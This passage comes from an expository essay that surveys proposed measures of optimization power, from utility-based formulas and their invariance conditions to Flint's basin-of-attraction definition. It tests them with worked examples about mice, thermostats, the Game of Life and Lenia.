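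The plain rate of change meets the first criterion but not the second, since a constant rate gives growth in a straight line. Dividing the rate by the current expected utility produces the exponential, but then a negative expected utility that is still falling gets a positive score. Altair therefore divided by the absolute value, though he found the absolute value ad hoc. *Optimisation Measures* adapts the idea to a comparison between a default and an achieved distribution. If E(p) is the expected utility by default and E(pₐ) the expected utility achieved, then

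OP = [E(pₐ) − E(p)] / |E(p)|

A system that raises its expected utility from 1 to 2 scores 1, as does one that raises it from 2 to 4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant leaves the score unchanged, but adding a constant to every utility changes it. The seeking mouse scores 1 if eating is worth 1 and going hungry 0, one third if they are worth 2 and 1, and infinity if they are worth 1 and −1, because the default expected utility is then zero (own calculation).

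Altair saw the problem and suggested that utility may have a real zero after all. Every optimizer needs some resources to exist and act, such as energy for an organism or hardware for a program. An optimizer with none would have zero utility, so losing the last of them would be a disaster, as the formula implies. He acknowledged that if this is right, there is more to utility than the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose theorem derives utilities from consistent choices between gambles. The suggestion has some appeal for a firm that can go bankrupt. But we can't tell from a mouse's choices where its zero lies, and many goals, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees, have no obvious connection with the optimizer's own resources.

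The formula can't be continuous where the default's expected utility is zero, although *Optimisation Measures* lists continuity among its properties. Going from 0.001 to 0.002 scores 1 and going from 0.001 to 0.003 scores 2, even though all three utilities are practically zero (own calculation). Altair had already pointed out this singularity.

A commenter on his post disputed the second criterion. The commenter thought utility can grow exponentially only because optimization power can grow too, so constant power should produce slower growth and the plain rate of change would be an adequate measure. Another commenter proposed dividing by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of the agent's options. The result doesn't change when a constant is added to the utility function or when the function is multiplied by a positive constant.

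### Utility as description length

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) seems to offer a score in bits directly. It starts from the idea that an efficient code gives common things short descriptions. Morse code, for example, uses one dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". A code designed for a world in which a building site probably has a finished house on it would give houses short descriptions and piles of lumber long ones, so builders shorten the site's description by building the house.

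Any utility function over a finite number of outcomes gives rise to such a code. Assign each outcome the probability

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y)

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The best code for q describes x in −log₂ q(x) bits, which works out as log₂ Σ 2^u(y) minus u(x). The first term is the same for every outcome, so each extra unit of utility saves exactly one bit. Utilities of 0, 3 and 4 give descriptions of 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits (own calculation). Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same thing as minimizing the average length of the description.

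This measure of optimization depends on the arbitrary scale of the utilities, a defect that a utility-based score was supposed to avoid. Doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 doesn't change any choice, but it increases the gap between the worst and best outcomes from 4 bits to 8. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the difference in bits between two actions is just their difference in expected utility, measured in an arbitrary unit. Wentworth had already noted that each utility function has a family of codes, one for every positive multiplier.

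The equivalence is more useful for interpreting utilities, which was mostly his aim. The average description length is the entropy of the achieved distribution plus its KL divergence from q. So a utility maximizer makes the world both more predictable and more like the model q.

Entropy and divergence from q both matter. In the case with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the middle outcome for certain and an even gamble on the best and worst have the same divergence from q, 1.64 bits, but the gamble also has 1 bit of entropy, so its average description is 2.64 bits long. The default of one third each is the closest of the three to q, at 0.73 bits, although its expected utility is lower than that of the certain middle outcome (own calculation). Wentworth shows how to hold the entropy fixed so that only the divergence matters. To compare an outcome chosen by a coin flip with one chosen by a die roll,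 we can suppose that someone always flips the coin and rolls the die, and include both results in the description of the world, so that the agent only decides which result matters.

In the discussion of the post, a commenter imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, of which someone likes three quarters and hates the rest. Specifying one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits instead of 100, so satisfying this person seems to be worth only 0.42 bits, however strong the preference. Wentworth replied that this is correct, because such a large target is easy to hit. But 0.42 bits is the score under Yudkowsky's measure. Under Wentworth's code, moving from a hated state to a liked one shortens the description by 1 bit if the utilities are 0 and 1, and by 50 bits if they are 0 and 50 (own calculation).

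A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that the scale of a utility function might be meaningful after all. Real systems may choose better options more often rather than always choosing the best one, and the scale would then show how large a difference in utility has to be before it affects the system's choices. The reply was a question about how to find that scale.

### Six conditions and what satisfies them

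*Optimisation Measures* turns from particular formulas to the conditions that a formula should meet. A measure OP(p, pₐ, u) takes a default distribution, an achieved distribution and a utility function, and returns a number, which may be infinite. The post lists six formal conditions:

1. Continuity. Small changes in p, pₐ or u make only small changes in the score.
2. Invariance under positive scaling. OP(p, pₐ, αu) = OP(p, pₐ, u) for every α > 0.
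3. Invariance under translation. OP(p, pₐ, u + β) = OP(p, pₐ, u) for every number β.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility. If E(pₐ) = E(p), then OP(p, pₐ, u) = 0.
5. Strict monotonicity. If E(pₐ) > E(p_b), then OP(p, pₐ, u) > OP(p, p_b, u).
6. Convex-linearity. If a system follows action a with probability λ and action b otherwise, its score is λ OP(p, pₐ, u) + (1 − λ) OP(p, p_b, u).

Yudkowsky's measure meets conditions 2, 3 and 6 but fails the others. Condition 6 holds exactly when we can score each outcome separately and then average the scores, just as entropy averages the information content of single outcomes. The post adds an informal seventh condition, that the measure be interesting and not weird. "Interesting" means it might lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly, and "not weird" rules out sensitivity to impossible outcomes.

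Proposition 1 of the post characterizes every measure that meets the six formal conditions. In slightly different notation, each of them has the form

OP(p, pₐ, u) = [E(pₐ) − E(p)] / s(p, u)

Here s is a positive number that sets the scale. It varies continuously with p and u, stays the same if we add a constant to the utilities, and doubles if we double them.

The proof starts from condition 6, which makes the score an average of separate scores for the outcomes. Condition 5 requires these outcome scores to rank all gambles exactly as u does. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, they must therefore equal u times a positive multiplier, plus a constant. Condition 4 fixes the constant by requiring the default to score zero. Only the multiplier is left, and conditions 2 and 3 specify how rewriting the utilities must affect it.

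The conditions therefore allow only rescaled expected utility. The table applies three possible scales to the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, with each outcome equally likely by default (own calculation). The second and third scales follow a commenter's suggestions under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*.

| Scale s | Middle outcome for certain | Even gamble on best and worst | Best outcome for certain |
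|---|---|---|---|
| Best utility minus worst | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.42 |
| Standard deviation of utility by default | 0.39 | −0.20 | 0.98 |
| Best utility minus default average | 0.40 | −0.20 | 1 |

In every row, the sure thing scores above the default and the gamble scores below it, as with expected utility. The scores in each row are also in the same proportions, so the choice of scale matters only when we compare different goals or different defaults.

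Each of these scales also has a weakness. With the first, adding an impossible outcome with a hugely negative utility pushes every score toward zero, the same failure described in the posts for their utility-share formula. The standard deviation ignores impossible outcomes, but is zero if the default is certain. The third scale is zero if the default is already sure to give the best outcome. The post's own example, the difference between the utilities of two fixed outcomes, has a worse defect, because it is negative if the first outcome is worse than the second, and every improvement then gets a negative score (own working).

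MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call Proposition 1 moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure can meet all six conditions, though they leave open that a subtler choice of scale might give one. An uninteresting measure may still be good enough in practice. With the standard deviation as the scale, the seeking mouse scores 1, the 80% mouse 0.6, the random mouse 0 and the avoiding mouse −1 (own calculation). Most people would rank the mice in that order. The commenter who proposed this scale recommended giving up on bits altogether.

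### Objections to the conditions

One commenter on *Optimisation Measures* couldn't see why anyone would accept conditions 4 and 5. Suppose you want to maximize your expected income, and you can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more. Condition 5 implies that the robbery involves less optimization, although it is much harder to do.

The reply conceded that optimization power might reasonably mean how difficult a result is to achieve rather than how desirable it is. It defended the conditions by suggesting that we may want to credit only useful optimization. For example, a person who robs banks without enjoying it or making much money has done something difficult but not very impressive. Desirability may also be a rough guide to how many options a person had, since people try to get desirable results and seldom try to get difficult ones.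 Another commenter asked whether there was an alternative to dropping condition 6. A co-author answered that invariance should stay and that conditions 4 and 5 could probably be dropped, but only given an argument about what the measure is for.

The dispute is partly about what "optimizing for income" means. If it means getting more income than one otherwise would, the conditions are almost part of the definition. If it means overcoming obstacles to getting an income, the conditions are wrong, but then a utility function and two distributions over outcomes don't contain enough information, because they don't describe the obstacles.

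A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued against invariance by imagining two agents that are identical except for their goals, one of which is easy and the other impossible. A scale that applied to every utility function would have to compare how well the two optimize, even though only one succeeds. The commenter concluded that we should compare only agents with the same utility function, in which case the choice of units hardly matters. The reply was that the agent with the easy task probably does have more optimization power, and that invariance isn't a mistake just because comparisons between goals can be unfair.

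Condition 6 has the weakest support of the six, since it rests mainly on the analogy with information theory. It makes an improvement from 50% to 51% success count exactly as much as one from 99% to 100%. People who think the last percent is the hardest will want to reject it, and it is the one the two authors chose to drop.

They also listed three reasons why the whole project might be misguided. First, utility functions may already be the right concept, with nothing further to derive from them. Second, the right concept may have nothing to do with utilities, as Altair came to think. Third, looking for an analogue of information theory without a clear application in mind may put form over substance. Altair's response combined the first two. He thinks utility functions and optimization are two distinct, real concepts, and that maximizing a utility function is one kind of optimization, with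 additional structure.

### When every outcome is equally good

There is also a conflict inside the list, which the posts do not mention. The argument in this subsection is own working.

If an action raises expected utility, its score c is positive, because leaving the default unchanged scores 0 by condition 4 and doing better scores more by condition 5. Halving all the utilities repeatedly leaves the score at c, by condition 2. In the limit, all outcomes have a utility of zero, so the action no longer raises expected utility, and condition 4 requires a score of 0. The score therefore jumps from c to 0 at the limit, which violates condition 1.

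So conditions 1, 2, 4 and 5 cannot all hold for every utility function. *Optimisation Measures* allows any assignment of numbers to outcomes, including one that gives every outcome the same number, and on that reading no measure meets all six conditions. Proposition 1 is then only vacuously true, because nothing satisfies either side of it. Excluding constant utility functions fixes this, and the first scale in the table, best utility minus worst, then works for every remaining utility function.

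The exclusion removes a case that a definition of optimization ought to handle, where all outcomes are equally bad. How much it removes depends on the list of outcomes. If the list for the black-hole mouse includes eating, the utility function isn't constant, even though the mouse can't eat, and the first scale gives the mouse a score of 0. If the list contains only the black hole, the score is 0/0, which is undefined.

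The alternative is to set the score to 0 for constant utilities and accept the jump. In one sense the jump is harmless, because utilities have no unit. If a mouse's only possible outcomes are eating and going hungry, it either has a preference or doesn't, and there is no difference between preferring to eat by a little and preferring it by a lot.

In practice, however, someone has to estimate the utilities. Suppose the estimates are 0.501 for eating and 0.500 for going hungry. With the standard deviation as the scale, the seeking mouse scores 1, but an error of 0.002 in the first estimate could reverse the order and change the score to −1. A measure with a fixed unit, such as the plain gain in expected utility, would be close to zero in both cases. An invariant measure therefore can't treat near-indifference as almost the same as indifference. Where a problem has a natural unit, such as money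 or lives saved, it may be better to keep that unit and give up invariance.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

The replacement for convex-linearity came from the researcher Scott Garrabrant. His idea starts from "disturbance", the KL divergence between the default and another distribution. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have been enough to do at least this well:

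OP⁺ = the minimum of D_KL(p ‖ p′) over all p′ with E(p′) ≥ E(pₐ)

An action that changes the world a great deal scores low if a much smaller change would have achieved the same expected utility. For example, suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4, the default gives each a probability of one third, and an action guarantees the middle one. The action rules out two outcomes that the default allows, so its own disturbance is infinite. But changing the probabilities to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 gives the same expected utility of 3 with a disturbance of only 0.14 bits, so the action scores 0.14 (own calculation).

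OP⁺ is zero for any action that lowers expected utility, so the post subtracts a second term for these actions. This term is the minimum of D_KL(pₐ ‖ p′) over all p′ with E(p′) ≥ E(p), which measures the smallest change that would make the achieved distribution pₐ at least as good as the default p. The even gamble on the best and worst outcomes scores −0.02, so Garrabrant's measure, unlike Yudkowsky's, orders the sure thing, the default and the gamble correctly.

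The formula is easy to work out for a target with an even default, such as the mouse's cheese. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the last column shows the result with the two distributions swapped in both terms (own calculation, in bits).

| Chance of success | Score as proposed | Score with the KL arguments reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −∞ |
| 20% | −0.28 | −0.32 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
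| 90% | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| 100% | ∞ | 1 |

The proposed measure gives the seeking mouse an infinite score and the avoiding mouse only −1, though both control the outcome equally well. The imbalance comes from the second term, which treats a loss as damage to repair rather than as something the system aimed for. A footnote in *Optimisation Measures* offers a version for deliberate harm, based on the smallest disturbance needed to do at least as badly. (As printed, the footnote requires only that p′ be no better than the default. The default itself satisfies this, so the term would always be zero. The intended condition must be "no better than the achieved distribution".) With this version, the avoiding mouse scores −∞. If we also reverse the arguments, the seeking mouse scores 1 and the avoiding mouse scores −1.

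The infinite score for certain success is hard to defend. A doctor whose treatment raises the recovery rate from 99% to 100% scores infinity, but would score 0 if all patients recovered untreated. The measure is therefore discontinuous here too, although the post claims it is continuous. With the arguments reversed, the doctor scores 0.01 bits in the 99% case, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure (own calculation).

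But the reversed version gives an infinite score to any chance of success if the default is certain to fail, as with an absent mouse, which never gets cheese. The original version gives finite scores in that case, 1 bit for the random mouse and 2.32 bits for the 80% mouse. So the order of the arguments should depend on whether certainty is more likely in the default or in the achieved distribution.

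By Sanov's theorem, a standard result in probability theory, the reversed score for doing better than the default is the rate at which matching the system by luck becomes less likely as the number of runs grows. The mouse that eats 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, and the chance that a coin-flipping mouse eats at least that often over n runs shrinks roughly like 2^(−0.28n). This score applies Yudkowsky's idea to a system's average utility over many runs, and it avoids the problem his measure has with gambles because it takes the average before computing the improbability.

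Without convex-linearity, a single outcome has no score of its own, which the post compares to having a notion of entropy without a notion of information. For example, a mouse that seeks the cheese on half its runs and moves at random on the rest eats 75% of the time. Its score under the proposed measure is 0.21 bits, but the average of the two behaviours' scores would be infinite (own calculation).

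Scores also do not necessarily add up across tasks. The two authors thought this property worth studying next because Shannon had required it of information. Suppose a seeking mouse and a random mouse face separate pieces of cheese, and utility is the number of mice that eat. Their separate scores, with the arguments reversed, total 1 bit. Scoring them as a pair uses their average of 1.5 meals, which two mice that each eat 75% of the time would match with a disturbance of only 0.38 bits (own calculation).

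### Matching a quantilizer

*Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* describes another utility-based measure that doesn't change when the utility function is rescaled. It uses a hypothetical system called a *quantilizer*, which ranks all available actions by utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the best 10% if q = 0.1), weighted by some base distribution. To score a real system, we find the quantilizer that performs equally well and take −log₂ q. The measure is meant to help check whether a method for training AI systems serves some goals much better than others, which requires scores that don't depend on the units of each goal's utility function.

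The post defines q as the *smallest* fraction for which the quantilizer does at least as well as the system, but this must be a mistake for "largest". A smaller fraction generally means better actions, so if one fraction is good enough, all smaller ones are too, and there is no smallest. The post notes a related problem: when a utility function is flat near the top, many actions are equally good and may look much more optimized than they are. Using the largest fraction removes this problem. If all actions are equally good, the largest fraction is 1 and the score is 0 (own working).

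If the base distribution gives equal weight to moving toward the cheese and moving away from it, the seeking mouse scores 1 bit. The 80% mouse matches a quantilizer with q = 0.625, so it scores 0.68 bits. The random mouse scores 0, and so does the avoiding mouse, because the measure doesn't go below zero. In the example with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the sure middle outcome scores 0.36 bits and the gamble scores 0, the same as the default (own calculation).

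These scores are never lower than those from the reversed version of Garrabrant's OP⁺. Restricting the base distribution to its top fraction q is a disturbance of −log₂ q bits, and Garrabrant's measure takes the minimum over all disturbances, including that one. The two scores are equal for the seeking mouse. For the 80% mouse, this score is 0.68 bits and Garrabrant's is 0.28, because removing the worst actions entirely uses more bits than a modest improvement requires.

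The post leaves the base distribution open, but for a fully general measure it suggests giving simpler policies more weight, so that a goal only a complicated policy can achieve requires more optimization. A commenter replied that this could have odd results, because a policy that takes trillions of pages of code would count as simple if someone in a very simple universe wrote it down in a prominent place, where it is easy to point to.

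## Moving to a target from many starting points

The measures built on utility functions compare a system's results with a default, and most of their scores depend on which default is chosen. With a thermostat, we can seemingly avoid that choice. We can open a window until the room cools to 12 degrees, close it, and see whether the temperature returns to 20. If it returns to 20 from 12, 15 and 25 degrees, 20 looks like a target, whatever temperature the room would have reached without the thermostat.

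Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from any point in a larger set of starting configurations, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way.

A *configuration* is the complete state of the system at one moment, and the *configuration space* contains all the states the system could be in. The *basin of attraction* contains the starting states from which the system reaches the target. For a ball in a valley, the target is the bottom and the basin is the whole valley. Flint does not use symbols, but the basin can be defined with them. Let f be the rule that turns each configuration into the next, and let K be the target set. A configuration x is in the basin if the sequence x, f(x), f(f(x)), … enters K and stays there.

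Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of 2. It looks for the lowest point of (x² − 2)² by starting from a guess and repeatedly moving it a little way downhill:

x → x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

If someone overwrites the estimate of √2 while the program is running, the next steps correct it. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such interference. Flint writes that the first guess can be any number, but the basin excludes some numbers. A guess of −1 leads to −√2, a guess of 0 stays at 0, and guesses above about 22.4 produce estimates that swing further and further from the answer (own calculation). Flint describes a system pushed past the edge of its basin as dying, and he holds that every basin has an edge, so the program still satisfies the definition.

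A program can also find a minimum without converging on it. One commenter described a program that derives a formula for the slope and solves for where it equals zero. The program never holds a running estimate to correct, and overwriting its half-finished algebra would spoil the answer. It is therefore less robust than the step-by-step program, although it solves the same problem at least as well (own reasoning).

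In Flint's terms, *robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from and how large they can be. A self-driving car may recover if someone moves it to another street, but not if someone scrambles its memory. A review of Flint's essay called the robustness requirement redundant, because a system pushed to another point in its basin will reach the target anyway. That is right for a single push, but not for a window that stays open all winter, which changes the rule f as well as the current state (own reasoning).

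The definition treats an optimizer and the thing it optimizes as a single system. A building site includes the workers, the materials and the blueprint, and we ask only whether it tends to end up with a house on it. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the workers rebuild it the next day. Flint treats divisibility into optimizer and optimized as a separate property, *duality*, which some optimizing systems have and others lack. A robot that moves a vase has a high degree of duality. The robot can cope if someone moves the vase, but slight damage to its own circuits may stop it.

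His third property, *retargetability*, is whether a microscopic change would give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no change that small will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley.

### Flint's cases

| System | Optimizing system? | Flint's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone pushes it on the way. |
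| The same ball with a robot that wants it at the bottom | Yes, more strongly | The robot can also lift the ball over a barrier. |
| Moving billiard balls | No | Moving one ball changes where the balls come to rest. |
| Satellite in orbit | No | After a push, it stays in its new orbit. |
| Tree | Yes | It grows to full size from a seed, or from a stump. |
| Capped bottle of water | No | The water stays inside, but a molecule placed outside does not return. |
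| Rock on a beach | No | It stays in one piece, but does not move from a wide set of states to a narrower one. |
| A person's liver, as an optimizer of income | No answer | The person and the economy form an optimizing system, but no single part does the optimizing. |
| The universe | No, or extremely weakly | Nearly all possible configurations are already in the target set, the states of maximum entropy. |

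The robot makes the ball's movement toward the target more robust in some ways and more fragile in others. Flipping one bit in the robot's code could disable it, and flipping a sign could make it carry the ball to the highest point. Flint concludes that systems fall on a spectrum from the ball alone to the ball with a capable robot, with no sharp line between optimizing and not optimizing.

The tree is his main reason for not looking for an optimizer inside the system. Natural selection produced the first tree, but it does not drive the growth of this one. DNA is a better candidate, but every cell has a copy, and damaging a few copies hardly affects the tree. DNA also does nothing without the cell around it. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape, so the target has to be the set of all full-grown trees rather than one particular shape.

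Flint treats the liver in the same way. He argues that asking whether it optimizes a person's income is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan replied that a liver is clearly an optimizer, since it reliably performs various tasks and helps keep the body stable, but that it does not optimize income. This is a real drawback of Flint's approach, because a definition that applies only to whole systems cannot be used to judge whether Filan is right.

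Some of the other verdicts depend on which target we consider. The billiard balls always come to rest, even if someone moves one along the way. "All balls at rest" is therefore a target that the table reaches from every start, and it is a tiny part of the space of possible positions and speeds (own reasoning). A commenter made a similar point about the satellite. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere slowly brings it down, so the satellite is an optimizing system whose target is to become burnt debris on the ground. If it has thrusters that hold its orbit, the target is that orbit and drag is the disturbance.

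Flint lists a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that attracts a system. This conflicts with his verdict, because a system returns to a limit cycle after a small push, but his satellite does not return to its orbit (own reasoning).

The same commenter complained that Flint excludes the bottle cap only by choosing a basin equal to the target. If the cap let water molecules in but not out, and the bottle stood in a sealed room, all the water in the room would eventually end up in the bottle. That would be an optimizing system, but it doesn't undermine Flint's exclusion of the ordinary cap, because once the target is fixed, the basin depends on how the system behaves. An ordinary cap lets no water in, so the basin contains no states with water outside the bottle (own reasoning). The cap is harder to exclude if the target is the cap's own shape. Another commenter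 noted that a cap springs back when someone bends it slightly, so it is an optimizing system for that shape.

### The mice

To apply the definition to the mice, let a configuration record where the mouse and the cheese are (own working).

| Case | Where the system ends up | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking mouse | mouse at the cheese | Yes |
| Avoiding mouse | mouse on the side without cheese | Yes |
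| Random mouse | either | No |
| 80% mouse | mouse at the cheese, 80% of the time | Unclear, since Flint sets no threshold for a "tendency" |
| Fixed-cheese mouse | mouse at the cheese, on the right | Depends on whether we may move the cheese |
| Black-hole mouse | mouse in the black hole | Yes |

The seeking and avoiding mice are both optimizing systems, but this definition gives them different targets, which entropy reduction does not. It also distinguishes the two versions of the fixed-cheese mouse if moving the cheese counts as a disturbance, because only the animal would follow the cheese.

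The black-hole mouse reaches the black hole from every start and despite any push, so it satisfies the definition as well as the seeking mouse does. This is a clear failure of the definition if we want to exclude outcomes that a system cannot affect. Flint accepted this kind of result. When a commenter asked whether a galaxy with a large black hole at its centre optimizes for a bigger black hole, he said it does, in the same way as a ball rolling downhill.

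The two mice differ in retargetability. A small change in the seeking mouse's brain could make it avoid the cheese, but no change to the other mouse would keep it out of the black hole (own reasoning).

### How small the target must be

The definition excludes the rock only because it requires the target to be smaller than the basin, and Flint doesn't say how much smaller. Suppose a system with a million configurations stays wherever it starts, except that it moves from one particular configuration to a neighbour. The other 999,999 configurations form a target that the system reaches from every start and after every disturbance (own example). This target is smaller than the whole space by one configuration, so the system counts as an optimizing system on the weakest reading of the definition, even though it hardly does anything.

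A commenter who worried about this case suggested using a ratio. We could define the degree of optimization as

log₂ (size of basin / size of target)

The system with a million configurations then scores about 0.0000014 bits and the rock scores 0. A ball that rolls to one of 1,000 positions from any of them scores about 10 bits (own calculation). Flint agreed in discussion that relative size could measure the degree of optimization. But this formula is Yudkowsky's score for reaching the target, with a default in which every configuration in the basin is equally likely. So this approach avoids choosing a default only if we don't use it to measure how much optimization there is.

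Counting also fails when configurations vary continuously, because any stretch of ground contains infinitely many points. We can measure length instead, but the result depends on which variable we use to record position. If x runs from 0 to 1 and the target is any value below 0.1, the target takes up 10% of the space. If we record √x instead, the same target takes up 32% (own calculation). A single-point target has zero length either way, so every ball that settles at one exact point gets an infinite score.

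The mathematical theory of attractors requires fewer assumptions. An attractor is roughly a set of states that a system approaches from a surrounding basin and stays in once there. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) requires the basin to have nonzero size but does not depend on a particular way of measuring it. It also mentions *minimal* attractors, which contain no smaller attractor.

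In the system of a million configurations, minimality rules out the set of 999,999 states as a target, because each of those states is an attractor by itself and only one of them draws in any other state. But minimality would be too strict for the tree. The set of all full-grown trees is not minimal if each final shape is stable, and a tree that loses a branch may end up in a different shape (own reasoning).

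Irrelevant details can also inflate the ratio. A commenter imagined describing a system with extra dummy dimensions that return to zero at every step. Twenty such dimensions with two possible values each add 20 bits to the ball's score without affecting how it rolls (own calculation). Similarly, a program that keeps setting a variable to zero scores 8 bits if the variable has 8 binary digits and 64 bits if it has 64. The commenter suggested requiring the simplest description of the system, but expected that observers with different ideas of simplicity would still disagree.

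### Whose probabilities

A group of researchers who tried in 2022 to connect Flint's definition with expected utility theory argued that size is always relative to an observer. A system follows only one path through its configuration space, so the other configurations are only possibilities, and two of the researchers hold that something is possible only relative to what an observer knows. The natural measure of size is probability, which they also consider subjective. The space, its dynamics and the target are therefore part of an observer's model of the world. This is their answer to the problem of the dummy switches, which an observer has no reason to include in the model.

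Measuring a target's size by its probability also means that if an observer knows a system reliably reaches its target, the target is not small. A perfect optimizer would have the largest possible target. The group considered using the probabilities that would hold if no optimizer were present, but did not know of a principled way to find them in general. Finding them is easier if the observer is unsure whether there is an optimizer, because the observer then already has probabilities for the case without one. But under this approach, an optimizing system would stop counting as one as soon as the observer recognized it.

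The puzzle is less serious if we keep starting points and end points separate. Suppose a ball is equally likely to start at any of 100 places in a valley. The chance that it starts at the bottom is 1%, and the chance that it ends there is 100%. An observer who knows exactly how balls roll can accept both figures, and we can call the target small because of the 1% (own reasoning). The group instead assigned probabilities to whole paths and asked how likely a path is to pass through a point, which mixes starting points with end points. However, the observer still has to say how likely each starting point is, and nothing in the valley determines that.

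Using the entropy of the final state instead of size, as one commenter proposed, still requires choosing a reference measure when the space is continuous. Without one, the result depends on the coordinates, as it does with Bostock's first measure.

### Closed systems and reversible physics

Flint wants to analyse physically closed systems so that nothing outside the system does the optimizing. This conflicts with the smallness condition, which requires the target to be small compared with the set of starting states. The laws of physics are reversible at the microscopic level, so two different exact states never lead to the same next state. If 1,000 starting states of a closed system are all in the target at some later time, they are still 1,000 different states, so the target must contain at least that many (own working). A commenter gave the thermodynamic version of this argument. When a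 mushroom grows in a sealed box, the mushroom, its surroundings and the heat it gives off have more possible microscopic arrangements than the soil and spores did.

Daniel C concludes that optimization can narrow only part of a closed system, and lists three ways to do it. An agent can release heat into the environment. It can measure the part and store the result, which moves the uncertainty into its own memory. Or it can use information it already has, as a controller in the flip-or-leave world does if it already holds a copy of the digit. Before the controller acts, the digit and the copy match, so together they have 1 bit of entropy. After it turns the digit into 0, the digit has no entropy, but the copy still has 1 bit (own example).

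The definition works only if we leave some detail out of the description. When a ball settles in a valley, we record its position and ignore the slight warming of the ground, which retains the information about where the ball started. Leaving out detail can also change whether a system qualifies. The universe barely qualifies if we count exact arrangements of particles, because nearly all of them have close to maximum entropy. It does qualify if we count large-scale descriptions, such as how hot each region is, because the target, equilibrium, is then only one description among very many (own reasoning). A commenter raised the same issue with a metal bar, whose temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern.

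Daniel C also proposes algorithmic entropy, a measure that doesn't depend on an observer's beliefs. In the simplest case, a state's algorithmic entropy is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. A gas with all its particles in one place has low algorithmic entropy because a short program can repeat the same coordinates. The measure depends on the choice of computer, though he cites an argument that this matters little for realistic ones. Algorithmic entropy may give an objective sense in which some targets are special, but not all targets have short descriptions. Someone who always restores the same jumbled arrangement of books is steering toward a state with high algorithmic entropy (own example).

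### Death as a target

Flint's definition does not require the target to be good for anyone. Conway's Game of Life provides the simplest example. Each cell of an endless grid is alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell becomes alive if exactly three are.

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Vika and Kumar, 2021) translates several of Flint's cases into that game. A block, a square of four live cells that never changes, corresponds to the bottle cap. A glider, which travels across the grid and does not recover its path after a collision, corresponds to the satellite. An eater, which destroys gliders that hit it and returns to its original shape, corresponds to the ball in a valley. The paper also imagines a mobile eater that looks for patterns to destroy, which corresponds to the robot that helps the ball.

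The definition places a pattern p in a context c, the rest of the board, and writes the combined board as c(p). The pattern is robust for a set of target boards P, within a set of contexts C, if for every c in C, the board that starts as c(p) reaches P at some step. A context can include a later disturbance, such as a glider that arrives after 100 steps. The basin is the largest set of contexts within which the pattern is robust for P.

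"Reaches" is a weak requirement, since a board can count as reaching the target P at the start. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* notes that any pattern is robust in all contexts if P contains every board in which the pattern has just been placed. The two authors mention a stricter version in which the board must also stay in P from some step on. They prefer small targets but don't define size. The possible measures they list include the number of boards in the target, the number of live cells, and the length of the shortest program that describes the target.

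The empty board was originally counted as an optimizing system because stray cells on it die out. The example was later withdrawn because stray cells also die out around any other finite pattern, which would make every finite pattern an optimizing system. A commenter accepted that result, arguing that if two distant planets are about to collide, the universe is an optimizing system for their collision, whatever people on Earth are doing, and that the two regions can be analysed separately.

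The same commenter doubted that death or high entropy could be a target, because there are so many ways to be dead that they fill most of the basin. The reply was that the example had a single target board, the empty one, and a basin of boards with no group of more than three live cells. (The limit should be two, because three cells in a row flip between horizontal and vertical forever.) So death is a target if we describe it as an empty board, but perhaps not if we describe it as any board without organized patterns. It seems odd for the answer to depend on the description, since the living patterns are gone either way.

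Some systems also converge to a bad outcome even though people trained them to do something else. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) examines programs that have learned to move toward a given goal in a grid. For each goal, it records which state follows each state. There are finitely many states and each has one successor, so every path eventually repeats a state and then stays in the same loop. The loop may be the goal itself, a wrong state where the program gets stuck, or a cycle of wrong states. Every starting state therefore belongs either to the goal's basin or to a "failure" basin.

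Under Flint's definition, a program that gets stuck in the same corner from most starting points is an optimizing system with that corner as its target (own reasoning). We can call this a failure only because we know which goal the researchers set. We can use the definition to correctly identify where the program tends to go, but not whether it was supposed to go there.

### Attractors and ergodic systems

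Every finite deterministic system ends in some loop, so every such system has an attractor. The reviewer of Flint's essay objected that his definition merely restates the idea of an attractor and omits the ability to learn, which makes agents special. An agent can steer many worlds toward its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this condition, the reviewer argued, the definition implies that bacteria optimize for infection and a warming climate optimizes for heat.

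Dovetail accepts that attractors are optimizers, but considers them boring ones, since people are usually interested in optimization because it is surprising or impressive. Treating agents as a separate, more interesting class is reasonable, but then the definition of optimization no longer explains why the seeking mouse seems different from the ball.

*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) studies moving creatures in Lenia, a deterministic artificial world. A creature's attractor is a continuous family of states rather than a single state, because it remains the same creature wherever it is and whichever way it faces. The paper defines a "cognitive basin" for each type of disturbance as the part of the full basin of attraction that this type can reach. If we similarly counted all of a satellite's orbits as one target, the satellite would stay in its target after a small push. It would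 still not be an optimizing system, because it would never have left the target (own reasoning).

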